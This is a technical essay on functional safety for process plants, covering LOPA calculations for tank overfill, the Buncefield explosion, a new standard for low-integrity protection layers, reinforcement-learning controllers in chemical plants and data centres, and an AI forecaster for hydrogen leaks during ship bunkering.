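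Suppose the owner of the petrol tank will tolerate one overflow in 20,000 years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Suppose also that the control system fails dangerously 0.1 times a year and that one BPCS layer has a PFD of 0.1. The trip then faces 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 demands a year, so it needs a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.01 = 0.005. The table varies the two assumptions about the control system.

| Dangerous control failures per year | PFD of the BPCS layer | PFD the trip needs | Level |
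|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| 0.1 | no credit | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |
| 1 | no credit | 0.00005 | SIL 4 |

The third row could describe a learned controller that fails once a year. That failure rate increases the risk reduction required from the trip by exactly as much as losing the credit for the BPCS layer. If both happen, the trip needs SIL 4, and the owner would do better to change the plant.

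If the owner keeps the trip from the first row when the learned controller is installed, overflows will occur 0.0005 times a year, ten times the tolerable frequency. If the alarm also uses the same gauge as the new controller, and that gauge is what fails, the frequency rises to 0.005 a year, a hundred times the tolerable frequency.

The tank can also overflow for reasons unrelated to its controller. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, HSE, 2020) analyses a petrol tank filled by ship 50 times a year. The five initiating events are a stuck gauge, a delivery to the wrong tank, a wrong calculation of the free space, an excess delivery from the ship, and a valve that fails to close. Chambers puts the gauge failure at 0.1 a year and the next three, all human errors, at 0.25 a year each, or one in 200 deliveries. The tolerable frequency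 is 10⁻⁷ a year, because an explosion could kill people outside the site.

Individually, the first four events each require a SIL 1 trip and the valve failure requires none. Added together, they require a PFD of 0.0046, which is SIL 2. Chambers credits the gauge's high-level alarm against the human errors but not against a failure of the gauge.

On the same figures, a worse controller that raised this tank's gauge-and-control failure rate from 0.1 to 1 a year would lower the required PFD from 0.0046 to about 0.0019. The trip would have to be a little over twice as good, compared with ten times in the simpler example. The increase is smaller here because human errors accounted for about four-fifths of the risk before the change.

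Letting software choose the tank and calculate the free space could well make those errors rarer. But they would then be BPCS failures, so an owner who had been claiming two BPCS layers against them would be allowed only one under the standard.

### Assumed failure rates

A LOPA is only as accurate as the failure rates used in it. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that British fuel storage sites had submitted to HSE after Buncefield. Many put the failure rate of the automatic tank gauge at 10⁻⁵ per hour, roughly 0.1 a year, with no supporting evidence. The analysts had used as an estimate the lowest rate the standard lets anyone claim for an ordinary control system. HSE asks for performance data from the site itself where possible.

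They treated the protection layers in much the same way, usually giving the gauge hardware and the operator's response to an alarm a PFD of 0.1 copied from the standard without justification. Several claimed an even lower PFD for equipment that did not conform to the standard. Chambers and colleagues also found that many analyses failed to show independence between layers, often because the same level device or logic controller appeared in more than one of them. In one case, the gauge was listed both as the cause of the overflow and as part of the protection against it.

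### The Buncefield explosion

The Buncefield oil depot, north of London, is the standard example of a control system that failed far more often than such figures suggest. At 18:50 on 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol into Tank 912. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the level on the control room display stopped rising while the tank kept filling. By 05:37 petrol had begun to spill from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres had escaped when a cloud of vapour exploded soon after 06:01. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed no one, and the fire burned for five days.

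*Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards, reports that the tank gauge stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December, a rate of about 50 times a year. Later analyses often assumed a rate of 0.1 a year for tank gauges.

The Buncefield gauge stuck at a rate of about 50 times a year, but the customary figure of 0.1 a year counts only dangerous failures. Most of the stickings did no harm, because supervisors freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, or called in the maintenance contractor. One company in the 2009 review assumed, without giving a justification, that a tenth of its gauge failures were dangerous. The same fraction at Buncefield would give five dangerous failures a year, 50 times the customary figure. The customary figure would be right only if just one sticking in 500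 were dangerous.

An analyst would not have found the gauge's true failure rate in the site's records. Supervisors had not entered the 14 failures in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. The contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, never analysed why its staff had to come back so often.

The tank had three high-level alarms at successive levels, but all three took their readings from the stuck gauge, so none sounded. Even when the gauge worked, they were doubtful as protection, because the supervisors relied on them in different ways to control normal filling and sometimes let the level rise past the highest alarm. An alarm that operators use to decide when to stop a routine transfer is part of the control function, and an owner cannot also count it as protection against control failure.

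The last defence was a high-level switch with its own sensor, independent of the gauge, meant to close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound its own alarm. Technicians tested it by moving a lever that simulated a high level. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* explains that they then had to lock the lever back in the correct position with a special padlock, or the switch might not work in normal use. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, and installed the switch without it. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not told them otherwise. After the periodic tests, the lever stayed unsecured, either in the inoperable position or free to fall into it.

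The usual formula for the PFD, half the failure rate times the test interval, assumes that each test leaves the equipment in working order. At Buncefield, the way technicians left the switch after a test could disable it, so testing more often would not have helped.

A LOPA with the customary figures might have looked reassuring, since a gauge failure rate of 0.1 a year, an alarm with a PFD of 0.1 and a switch with a PFD of 0.1 give one overflow in 1,000 years. On the night of the overflow, the gauge failure had already disabled the alarms, and the switch had probably been inoperable since its last test. Preventing the overflow therefore depended on somebody noticing that the display had stopped moving, which was difficult because the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the site's only gauging screen.

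The supervisors also could not work out the level for themselves, because they could not see the flow rate on the pipeline filling the tank. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

None of this equipment used machine learning. An independent switch in working order would very probably have stopped the delivery, so Buncefield supports the principle of separate protection. But the regulators also describe how the gauge's unreliability increased the dependence on the switch, which was often inoperable. An owner who installs a learned controller because the trip will catch its mistakes is in a similar position if nobody checks after each test that the trip works.

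### ISA-84.91.03 and low-integrity protection layers

IEC 61511 covers the SIS in detail, but for years no consensus standard covered how owners should manage protective functions for which they claimed a risk reduction factor of ten or less. Each company followed its own practice for interlocks and alarms in ordinary control systems. The International Society of Automation, an American standards body, published ANSI/ISA-84.91.03 in late 2025 to fill this gap.

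It applies to instrumented functions with an RRF of 10 or less that are not part of a SIS, which it calls low-integrity protection layers. According to Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, owners must do the following:

- identify the functions on which they rely for risk reduction
- control changes to them
- manage bypasses
- test their performance
- keep documents showing that they will work when needed

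Summers, who co-chaired the committee, says it deliberately avoided writing another IEC 61511. Marszal adds that owners have to verify the design but do not necessarily need a SIL calculation. The first item may be the most demanding. Summers says many companies ran a LOPA only when they expected to need a SIS, so they did not formally manage their other protective functions. Some of these companies may now have to examine many more accident scenarios.

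Compliance with the standard is voluntary. Kevin Klein, the other co-chair and a Chevron engineer, expects it to matter mostly after accidents, when investigators look for a benchmark and ask whether the company followed an equivalent approach.

It would have addressed some of what went wrong at Buncefield. A documented design for the high-level switch might have recorded what the padlock was for, and bypass management would have covered a test lever in the wrong position. Simply requiring tests would have achieved little, since technicians were already testing the switch.

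However, the standard deals with protective functions, and a LOPA also relies on the controller's failure rate. An owner could manage every alarm and interlock correctly and still retrain the controller without revisiting the failure rate of 0.1 a year in the first column of the analysis. The remedy IEC TR 61511-4 describes for the SIS is to collect performance data continually and compare it with the assumptions in the risk analysis. It would make sense to do the same for a learned controller.

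### Whether a learned function could be the protection layer

Clause 9.3 sets no condition on how engineers produce the software of a BPCS protection layer, so they could in principle credit a learned function with the factor of ten. On the petrol tank, the function might estimate the level from the pumps, valves and temperature, and close a second inlet valve when its estimate disagrees with the gauge.

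A manageable number of tests can support a PFD of 0.1, whereas demonstrating a low failure rate takes decades of operation. If a function fails on one demand in ten, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 29. So 29 consecutive passes support a PFD of 0.1 with 95% confidence. The trip in the first row of the table, with a PFD of 0.005, would need 598. An owner could repeat the 29 tests after every retraining.

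Making the tests realistic is harder. A technician can test a float switch by lifting the float, because the switch responds only to the float's position. The learned function responds to a pattern across many inputs, so each test has to reproduce the pattern of an actual overfill, including the instrument errors that might be present at the time. Twenty-nine variations on one simulated overfill would support a claim about little beyond that overfill.

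Lack of independence will often be the decisive obstacle to claiming risk reduction. If one network both controls filling and monitors for overfilling, the owner can claim no risk reduction from the monitoring for overfills that the network itself causes. Two networks with separate sensors and valves would be better, but if engineers trained both on the same records from the same gauge, both may have learned to treat the gauge's errors as normal. The standard's list of items to check for dependence includes application programming and engineering tools as well as hardware.

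The function must also do more than advise. Some tank monitoring systems already check for stuck gauges, and the regulators note that later versions of the Buncefield system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. HSE does not accept such aids as protection layers, because they typically rely on the operator who is already responsible for stopping the transfer. It considers them part of the BPCS because they make that operator more reliable. HSE would treat a learned monitor that only displays a warning the same way. A function that closes its own valve could qualify, but it would need good input data, and the Buncefield control room did not have the flow rate.

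A simpler alternative to a learned layer is a second level sensor that closes a valve at a fixed height. It can be credited with the same tenfold risk reduction, is easier to test, and does not change when engineers retrain the controller. A learned function makes more sense where no single measurement shows the danger, as when a reaction is starting to run away but no temperature has yet passed its limit.

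If a plant's main controller is learned, the cautious choice is to give the BPCS no credit as a protection layer for events that the controller starts. HSE describes this as the simplest approach and notes that some operating companies follow it because independence is difficult to demonstrate. In the example with 0.1 control failures a year, this approach raises the requirement on the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

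## Learned controllers running chemical plants and data-centre cooling

Learned controllers run parts of a Saudi gas plant, a Japanese chemical plant and several data centres. Most of their developers describe the method as reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the highest score. It usually learns this in a simulator or from past records. All these controllers are part of the ordinary control system. The developers have published energy savings, but none has published how often a safety function had to act.

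### The gas plant at Fadhili

In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several learned controllers were running the acid gas removal unit at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. The unit removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas with an amine solution, then regenerates the solution with steam. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, so an accident there could have far more serious consequences than wasted steam.

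Yokogawa trained the controllers in a simulator of the plant, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to CENTUM VP, its distributed control system (DCS), so that they could rely on the plant's existing safety functions. A DCS is the usual form of basic process control system (BPCS) in a large plant.

In its announcement, Yokogawa did not say which measurements the controllers read or whether they move valves directly or write set-points, the target values that conventional control loops try to reach. It also did not identify the safety functions. This matters because an interlock programmed in the DCS shares the equipment that carries the controllers' commands, whereas an emergency shutdown system may have its own sensors, logic and valves.

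### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa first proved the same algorithm, called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant then owned by the chemical company JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, using waste heat from upstream processes and steam to make up any shortfall. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. *From Automation to Autonomy*, a Yokogawa presentation (Chai, 2026), reports that earlier attempts to automate the job with a predictive model and with fixed rules had failed.

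The learned controller runs on a separate computer. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) places this computer just above the DCS in the control hierarchy and connects the two through OPC, a standard interface for industrial data. The controller receives process data and sends back how far each of the two valves should open. Yokogawa (2022) contrasts this with conventional optimising software, which gives a set-point to a PID loop, the standard feedback controller that corrects the difference between a measurement and its target. Without that loop, a bad output reaches the valve unless something in the DCS stops it.

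Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restrict what the controller may do, and the DCS alarms and interlocks stay active. The DCS works alongside emergency shutdown devices and fire protection, and the companies planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

Operators can stop the learned controller and return to normal DCS operation. For these two valves, that presumably means adjusting them by hand again, since no earlier automatic scheme had worked. The longer the controller runs, the fewer operators will have recent practice at this, so the plant would need to keep training them.

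Before handing over control, engineers compared the controller's decisions with past operating data, including periods when the plant had problems. For six months operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the accepted valve openings into the DCS themselves. The controller then ran the valves for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover. Plant staff recall in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that operators telephoned several times during that period to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

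The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Sakura says it has been in use for more than four years without model-related problems. It is less clear how long any one version has run. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the same model could stay in use after plant modifications, and Chai lists zero model changes. But according to the plant staff, a new, more stable version started in April 2022 and another was in development.

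### Cooling for data centres and other buildings

Data centres have adopted learned controllers for cooling, which can account for 30–40% of a large site's energy use. In March 2026 Phaidra, which develops such controllers, announced with NVIDIA and CoreWeave a method for liquid-cooled AI data centres. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

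One of the better documented trials took place in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller entirely on the site's past records. Every few minutes it reads about 80 values, such as air temperatures and server power, and directly sets a fan speed and a water-valve opening for each cooling unit. The operator first let it control 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, and eventually all of them. A fault in the learned controller would at first have left seven units under their own PID controllers, but once it controlled all 11, the same fault could slow every fan at once.

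Meta's controller has a narrower role. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that since 2021 the controller has written one set-point, the amount of air supplied to the servers, in a pilot region. The conventional building management system still runs the fans and handles temperature and humidity. Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres in 2024, but did not describe how control returns to the original set-point calculation.

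Both projects followed work at Google. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators, and by 2018 a successor was applying its own decisions. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the successor works. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards actions that would break its constraints or whose outcomes are too uncertain, and sends the best of the rest to the data centre. The local control system there checks the commands against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the AI system violates a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and operators can return to the on-site rules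 at any time.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could be a form of predictive control. The distinction matters little to a safety analysis because trained networks determine the commands either way.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of a similar algorithm at two sites equipped by the manufacturer Trane: a university's chiller plant and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller reads 50 measurements every five minutes and chooses 12 values, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run. These are set-points and on/off commands, and the building management system may alter them after its own safety checks.

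Trane's conventional rules ran the plant by default, and the learned controller took over only when an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or produced no command. Staff at either company could also switch the learned controller off, after which Trane had to switch it back on by hand.

Neither Google nor Luo and colleagues describe the chillers' own protective cut-outs, such as those for high refrigerant pressure. The commands pass through conventional checks, but nothing published shows which sensors and switches the cut-outs share with the control system.

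### Reported savings, trips and reversions

| Site | Reported by | Time under learned control | Saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fadhili | Yokogawa | under evaluation in October 2025 | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power | not stated |
| Yokkaichi | Control Global | 35 days, then over four years | about 40% of steam | manual control |
| Data centre in China | Zhan and colleagues | over 2,000 hours | 14–21% of cooling energy relative to server energy | PID control |
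| Meta pilot region | Meta | since 2021 | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | original control |
| Google data centres | Gamble and Gao | some months | about 30% of energy per unit of cooling | the sites' own history |
| Two buildings with Trane equipment | Luo and colleagues | alternate days for three months at each | 9% and 13% of energy | rules tuned for the trial |

These percentages are not comparable, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures may be a poor guide to savings at operators' own sites. Luo and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They alternated the two controllers daily, discarded data from the two hours after each handover, and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load.

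Much less has been published about safety. Yokogawa, Zhan and colleagues, Meta and Google have not published the number of demands on safety functions. For Fadhili, Yokogawa has not published the number of trips or reversions either. At Yokkaichi, the controller reportedly ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, and Yokogawa says it observed no problems in the longer test. Zhan and colleagues observed no violations of temperature limits, and Meta says conditions never went out of specification. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that control sometimes reverted to the conventional rules and that conflicting constraints sometimes left the controller with no permitted action, but they don't say how many times either happened.

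### Steadier control and narrower margins

A learned controller can reduce demands on the safety-related system by keeping the process steadier, since fewer large swings should lead to fewer trips. In the Chinese data centre, temperatures in the hot aisle behind the servers clustered around 29 °C and 31.5 °C under PID control, but stayed close to 30 °C under the learned controller.

But a steadier process also lets the owner run the plant closer to its performance limits, where efficiency or yield is often better. Yokogawa describes this as a benefit of conventional optimising software. Google at first restricted its controller to a narrow operating range, and planned to widen it as the technology matured.

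In the trials by Luo and colleagues, a learned controller operated exactly at a limit. The chilled water supply was not to exceed 45 °F (7.2 °C) on a master sensor. The chillers' own sensors read 2 °F higher, so a chiller set to 45 °F delivered water at 43 °F by the master sensor. The controller learned this difference and set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45 °F and saved energy while respecting the constraint. However, if the master sensor was the inaccurate one, the water was really at 47 °F. And if a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same command would have exceeded the limit until the controller adapted.

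A simple model shows how sensitive the demand rate is to the margin. Suppose that the temperature in the heated vessel varies randomly around its target in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and rises through the target once an hour on average, or 8,760 times a year. For a smoothly varying signal of this kind, the number of times a year that it rises past a trip point d degrees above the target is

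8,760 × e^(−d²/2σ²).

With the trip at 180 °C, this gives:

| Controller | σ | Target | Demands per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 °C | 170.5 °C | about 0.1 |
| Learned, same target | 1.5 °C | 170.5 °C | about 0.00002 |
| Learned, higher target | 1.5 °C | 172.8 °C | about 0.1 |
| Learned, higher still | 1.5 °C | 174.2 °C | about 5 |

At the old target, normal variation would almost never trip the heater. The owner can raise the target by 2.3 °C before the demand rate returns to its old value, but raising it another 1.4 °C multiplies the rate by about 50. Real plants don't follow the normal distribution this far from the average, and many demands come from equipment faults or sudden upsets, so the table can't be used to estimate the rate on an actual vessel. The table does show why an owner cannot infer a low demand rate from steady control alone.

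Suppose the trip has a PFD of 0.01. At 0.1 demands a year, the hazardous event happens 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. At five demands a year, the trip is no longer in low-demand mode, so the owner must set its target as a dangerous failure rate per hour.

If the tolerable frequency is still 0.001 events a year, and every dangerous failure of the trip could lead to the event, the target is 0.001/8,760, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range. A PFD of 0.01 needed only SIL 1. With a yearly test, that PFD corresponds to about 0.02 dangerous failures a year, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Keeping the old trip would therefore allow up to 0.02 events a year, 20 times the tolerable frequency.

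An owner would soon notice five trips a year. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 demands a year makes the hazardous event five times as frequent, but it is easier to miss because two years would pass, on average, before the first trip.

### Operating limits and protective limits

The word "constraint" covers several different things in these projects, and few of them would count as protection under IEC 61508 or IEC 61511.

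Some limits exist only as penalties in training. Zhan and colleagues reward their controller for low fan speeds and subtract a penalty for each temperature sensor in the cold aisle, from which the servers draw air. Before weighting, the penalty is ln(1 + e^(T−ρ)), where T is the temperature and ρ the threshold. It is 0.05 three degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at it and 3.05 three degrees above. Because the penalty rises smoothly, a large enough energy saving could outweigh the penalty for slightly exceeding the threshold. Their controller kept within the limits, but two other learned controllers on a small test rig with 22 servers used less energy by letting the air get too warm.

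Luo and colleagues' controller had 59 constraints on its commands, such as the range of a set-point, and 24 on the resulting measurements. Software can guarantee that a command stays in range, but the controller relied on a neural network to predict whether the water would be too warm in 15 minutes, and the owners tolerated small violations. When the constraints ruled out actions that the conventional rules were taking, the engineers relaxed them. That is sensible for limits on comfort and efficiency, but nobody should loosen a protective limit without revisiting the hazard analysis used to set it.

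Checks in the conventional control system are more robust than checks in the learned software, because a fault in that software does not disable them. Google's local verification and the rule-based limits at Yokkaichi may be of this kind, although the published accounts don't specify where the Yokkaichi limits run. But a check on commands does not detect danger in the process. If the DCS limits a valve to 80% open, the column can still overheat at 70% when the feed changes. To be credited with even the tenfold risk reduction available to a BPCS layer, a function has to measure the dangerous condition, respond in time, and work independently of the failure that caused the condition.

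The level band at Yokkaichi is an operating limit too. The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the plant's staff would like to reach 2%, mainly to improve quality, save energy and reduce workload. A separate high-level trip that shuts off the heat would be a protective limit if the owner had designated it as a safety function and tested it.

Automatic reversion to the conventional controller isn't enough to make a process safe, because that controller may take over when the temperature is already too high, and it can also fail. Google's smooth transfer avoids a sudden change in the commands, but the plant still needs a trip in case the new commands come too late.

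### Evidence of compliance with the four conditions

To leave the controller at Yokkaichi without a SIL, ENEOS Materials would need a record of dangerous failures for the DCS, the separate computer and the learned model, with a separate count for each model version. The record should include every operator stop and every time a limit overrode a command. If there were no dangerous failures, four years of running one version would support a claimed rate of about 0.75 dangerous failures a year, whereas the 35-day test alone would support a rate of about 31 a year. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so no version ran long enough to build up a useful record.

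The hazard analysis would have to cover every combination of positions of the two valves, a much smaller task than for the 22 outputs in the Chinese data centre. To demonstrate independence, the owner would need drawings that show where the emergency shutdown system gets its readings and whether it relies on either valve that the learned controller moves.

The owner would also have to show that the trip can handle the way the plant now runs. That requires test records for the trip, a count of demands before and after the change, and a new calculation whenever engineers raise a target or widen an operating range. The count should separate demands caused by the controller from those caused by the weather or a failed pump, since only the former can be used to check the controller's claimed failure rate.

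ENEOS Materials may well have documented all this. Japan's industry ministry subsidised the original test under an industrial safety programme, and managers from both companies had served on a committee that wrote the ministry's guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety. But the published accounts concentrate on performance, and outsiders cannot tell from them whether the shutdown system at Yokkaichi has its own level sensor.

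## Hydrogen bunkering and the ISO/IEC classes for AI outside the safety function

A recent design for refuelling ships with hydrogen shows where the shutdown system gets its readings, which the accounts of the Yokkaichi column do not. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, describe software that forecasts how a leak will spread, alongside a conventional emergency shutdown. (Lundteigen also wrote the Norwegian course text on functional safety.) They place the forecaster in a category for AI that has no impact on a safety function, taken from TR 5469, the ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety. The report's treatment of AI outside the safety function is hard to reconcile with IEC 61508.

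### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) classifies AI in two ways. The usage level describes the AI's role in relation to a safety function. The technology class describes how far existing functional safety standards can deal with the software.

Level A1 is for AI in a safety-related system that can make decisions automatically, such as a network that decides when to cut power to the vessel's heater. Level A2 is for AI in a safety-related system that cannot make decisions automatically, such as a network that only checks the trip's thermometer for signs of wear. ISO/IEC adds that the assessment can change if safety depends heavily on such a check. Levels B1 and B2 are divided in the same way, but are for AI that engineers use only while developing the system.

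Level C is for AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly. The technical report gives the example of an AI technique that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system". A learned heater controller fits, because it changes how often the trip has to act. A note also puts AI at level C if it clearly provides additional risk reduction and its failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. A network that warns of overheating before the trip acts would qualify, as long as the owner does not depend on the warning to reach the tolerable risk.

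Level D is for AI that is not part of a safety function and has no impact on one, "due to sufficient segregation and behaviour control". Segregation keeps the AI from corrupting or delaying the safety function, for example by isolating the two programs on a shared computer. ISO/IEC does not define behaviour control, but it presumably means conventional limits on what the AI can do to the equipment, since even a perfectly isolated controller can overheat the liquid.

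The technology classes are:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the software using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards do not work, and no known methods make up for this.

One system can contain elements of different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while ISO/IEC considers a deep learning model more likely to be class II or III.

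The technical report then combines levels and classes in a table, which reduces to two rows:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | existing risk reduction concepts | existing concepts plus additional requirements | no suitable methods known in 2024 | offline, during development |
| D | existing risk reduction concepts | existing risk reduction concepts | existing risk reduction concepts | online learning also possible |

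A class III network at level C has no known route to acceptance, just as if it were the trip itself, but at level D its class does not matter.

With online learning, the software keeps changing while it runs the plant. The ISO/IEC introduction warns that a continuously improving model moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. At level C, such a model could change the demand rate after the owner had calculated what the trip must achieve. The building cooling controller that Luo and colleagues retrained every day would be hard to fit into level C unless engineers treated each day's version as a new development and reviewed it before use.

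### A class III controller that meets the four conditions

Suppose the network on the heated vessel is class III and meets all four conditions for an undesignated control system, with a claimed rate of 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour and a SIL 3 trip matched to that rate. IEC 61508-1 then allows the owner to use the network without applying any of the standard's software requirements to it.

According to the table in TR 5469, the same network is at level C because it creates demands, and no suitable methods exist for class III software at that level. An owner who treated the table as a rule could not use the network.

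TR 5469 is an informative document, however, so its table is not binding. ISO/IEC presents both the scheme and the table as examples, intended to give insight into how to address AI in a specific application. An owner who complies with IEC 61508 does not breach any requirement by using a class III network at level C. But the table may still reflect expert knowledge of a danger that the four conditions miss.

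A second reply is that much machine learning may count as class II when it only controls equipment. ISO/IEC has engineers select the required properties case by case, and notes that the additional methods work better in some applications and usage levels than in others. The class therefore depends on the use as well as the software, and the same network could be class III as a trip and class II as a controller. As a trip, it would have to respond correctly on almost every demand, and nobody knows how to show that it would. As a controller, it only has to keep dangerous failures below about one a year. The owner can support that with an operating record, and can show that the trip copes even with the heater at full power.

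This reply is more convincing than the first, but it means the table adds little. Any controller that met the four conditions would be class II, and class III at level C would contain only the controllers that failed them.

The scheme seems to cover ordinary controllers. Its demand-rate example supports this reading, because the control system is the most obvious source of demands, and the report's scope includes conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. One could argue otherwise, because the clause containing the scheme is about AI in safety-related systems, and a heater controller in its own cabinet is outside them.

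The boundary between levels C and D is unclear too. An owner could assume that the network will cause constant demands and buy a trip reliable enough to handle them. The network would still change the demand rate, which suggests level C, but it could no longer raise the risk above the tolerable level, which suggests level D. ISO/IEC does not specify whether "no impact" refers to the demands or to the risk, so the hydrogen design could be classified at either level.

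### How the hydrogen forecaster works

Bunkering is the transfer of fuel to a ship's tank. Compressed hydrogen can leak where the supply pipe joins the ship's system, and may collect in the tank connection space, a confined compartment inside the vessel. Hydrogen has no colour or smell, ignites with very little energy, and burns at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air. In the design by Flehmig and colleagues, the emergency shutdown stops the pumps and closes the valves when a sensor, or a voting group of sensors, detects more than 4% hydrogen. Control-room operators can also trigger the shutdown by hand.

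Ordinary hydrogen sensors show only the current concentration. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD), a detailed simulation of the flow, can predict how the gas will spread, but one simulation takes hours and a leak develops in seconds. Flehmig and colleagues trained two models that together produce a forecast within seconds.

The first model estimates how fast hydrogen is escaping. It starts when any sensor reads above 0.9%. It consists of seven small neural networks, and the software averages their estimates. Each network receives the readings of 29 sensors at three successive moments, plus 15 calculated features such as the highest concentration and the spread of the gas. Strong disagreement among the networks is a sign that the estimate is unreliable. After ten seconds, the software holds the estimated leak rate constant for the rest of the leak.

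The second model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a range of likely values with each prediction. It uses the time, the estimated leak rate and a position in the compartment to predict the hydrogen concentration there, even if that position has no sensor. The operator sees one map of the predicted concentrations and another of their uncertainty.

Flehmig and colleagues knew of no open dataset for a ship's tank connection space, so they trained the model on data from releases in a rectangular laboratory channel 5.8 metres long. The data covers 22 experiments and 10 CFD simulations. Six of the simulations repeat experiments, so there are 26 different tests. The leaks ranged from 0.04 to 1.27 grams per second and lasted between one and four minutes. A real compartment would probably have fans and more obstructions, and the researchers say the model would need retraining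 for it. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

### Errors near the flammability limit

The first model's estimates of the leak rate were wrong by 0.052 grams per second on average, compared with a mean leak rate of 0.35 in the data. Given the true leak rate, the second model's predictions were wrong by an average of 1.76 percentage points by volume. The true rate is unknown in use, and when the second model was given the first model's estimate instead, its average error rose to 2.5 percentage points.

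Flehmig and colleagues compare the 1.8 points with the sensors' accuracy of 1 point. For an operator, the flammability limit of 4% is a more useful comparison. An error of 2.5 points is more than 60% of that limit, so a forecast of 1.5% could mean that the air is about to become flammable. Errors may be smaller at low concentrations, since the test readings averaged 10%, but the published averages do not separate out the readings near 4%.

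The predicted ranges meant to contain 95% of measurements contained 99%, which is safer than containing too few. But they were 12.8 percentage points wide on average, over three times the 4% flammability limit. If they are even half that wide around 4%, many will include both safe and flammable concentrations, and the operator will have to decide without much help from the model.

The first model severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, where there was little training data. The second model then predicts too little hydrogen, so the forecast the operator sees understates the danger most during the largest leaks. Flehmig and colleagues identify this problem and give it as a reason why the system must remain advisory.

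They do not report how much warning the forecast gives before a sensor reaches 4%. The software forecasts up to about 20 steps ahead, which is about 12 seconds if each step matches the sensors' rate of 1.6 readings a second. That is very little time to read a map, decide what to do and start a fan. The second model can predict further ahead, but only by assuming that the leak rate stays as it was in the first ten seconds.

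### Safeguards around the forecaster

The shutdown system in this design has its own sensors, a conventional logic solver and its own valves, and must meet the required SIL without the forecaster. The forecaster receives copies of the sensor readings but cannot operate anything. As the predicted concentration approaches 4%, the display shows a recommendation to slow the transfer, ventilate the space or turn on water sprinklers, and the operator decides whether to follow it.

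Flehmig and colleagues add two checks on the forecaster. An input guard uses expert-written rules to catch missing values, wrong formats and signals that have stopped changing. A monitoring component checks for inputs unlike the training data and for unusual behaviour inside the models. Both still need to be built and studied in detail, so the reported results do not show how many of the underestimated large leaks they would have caught.

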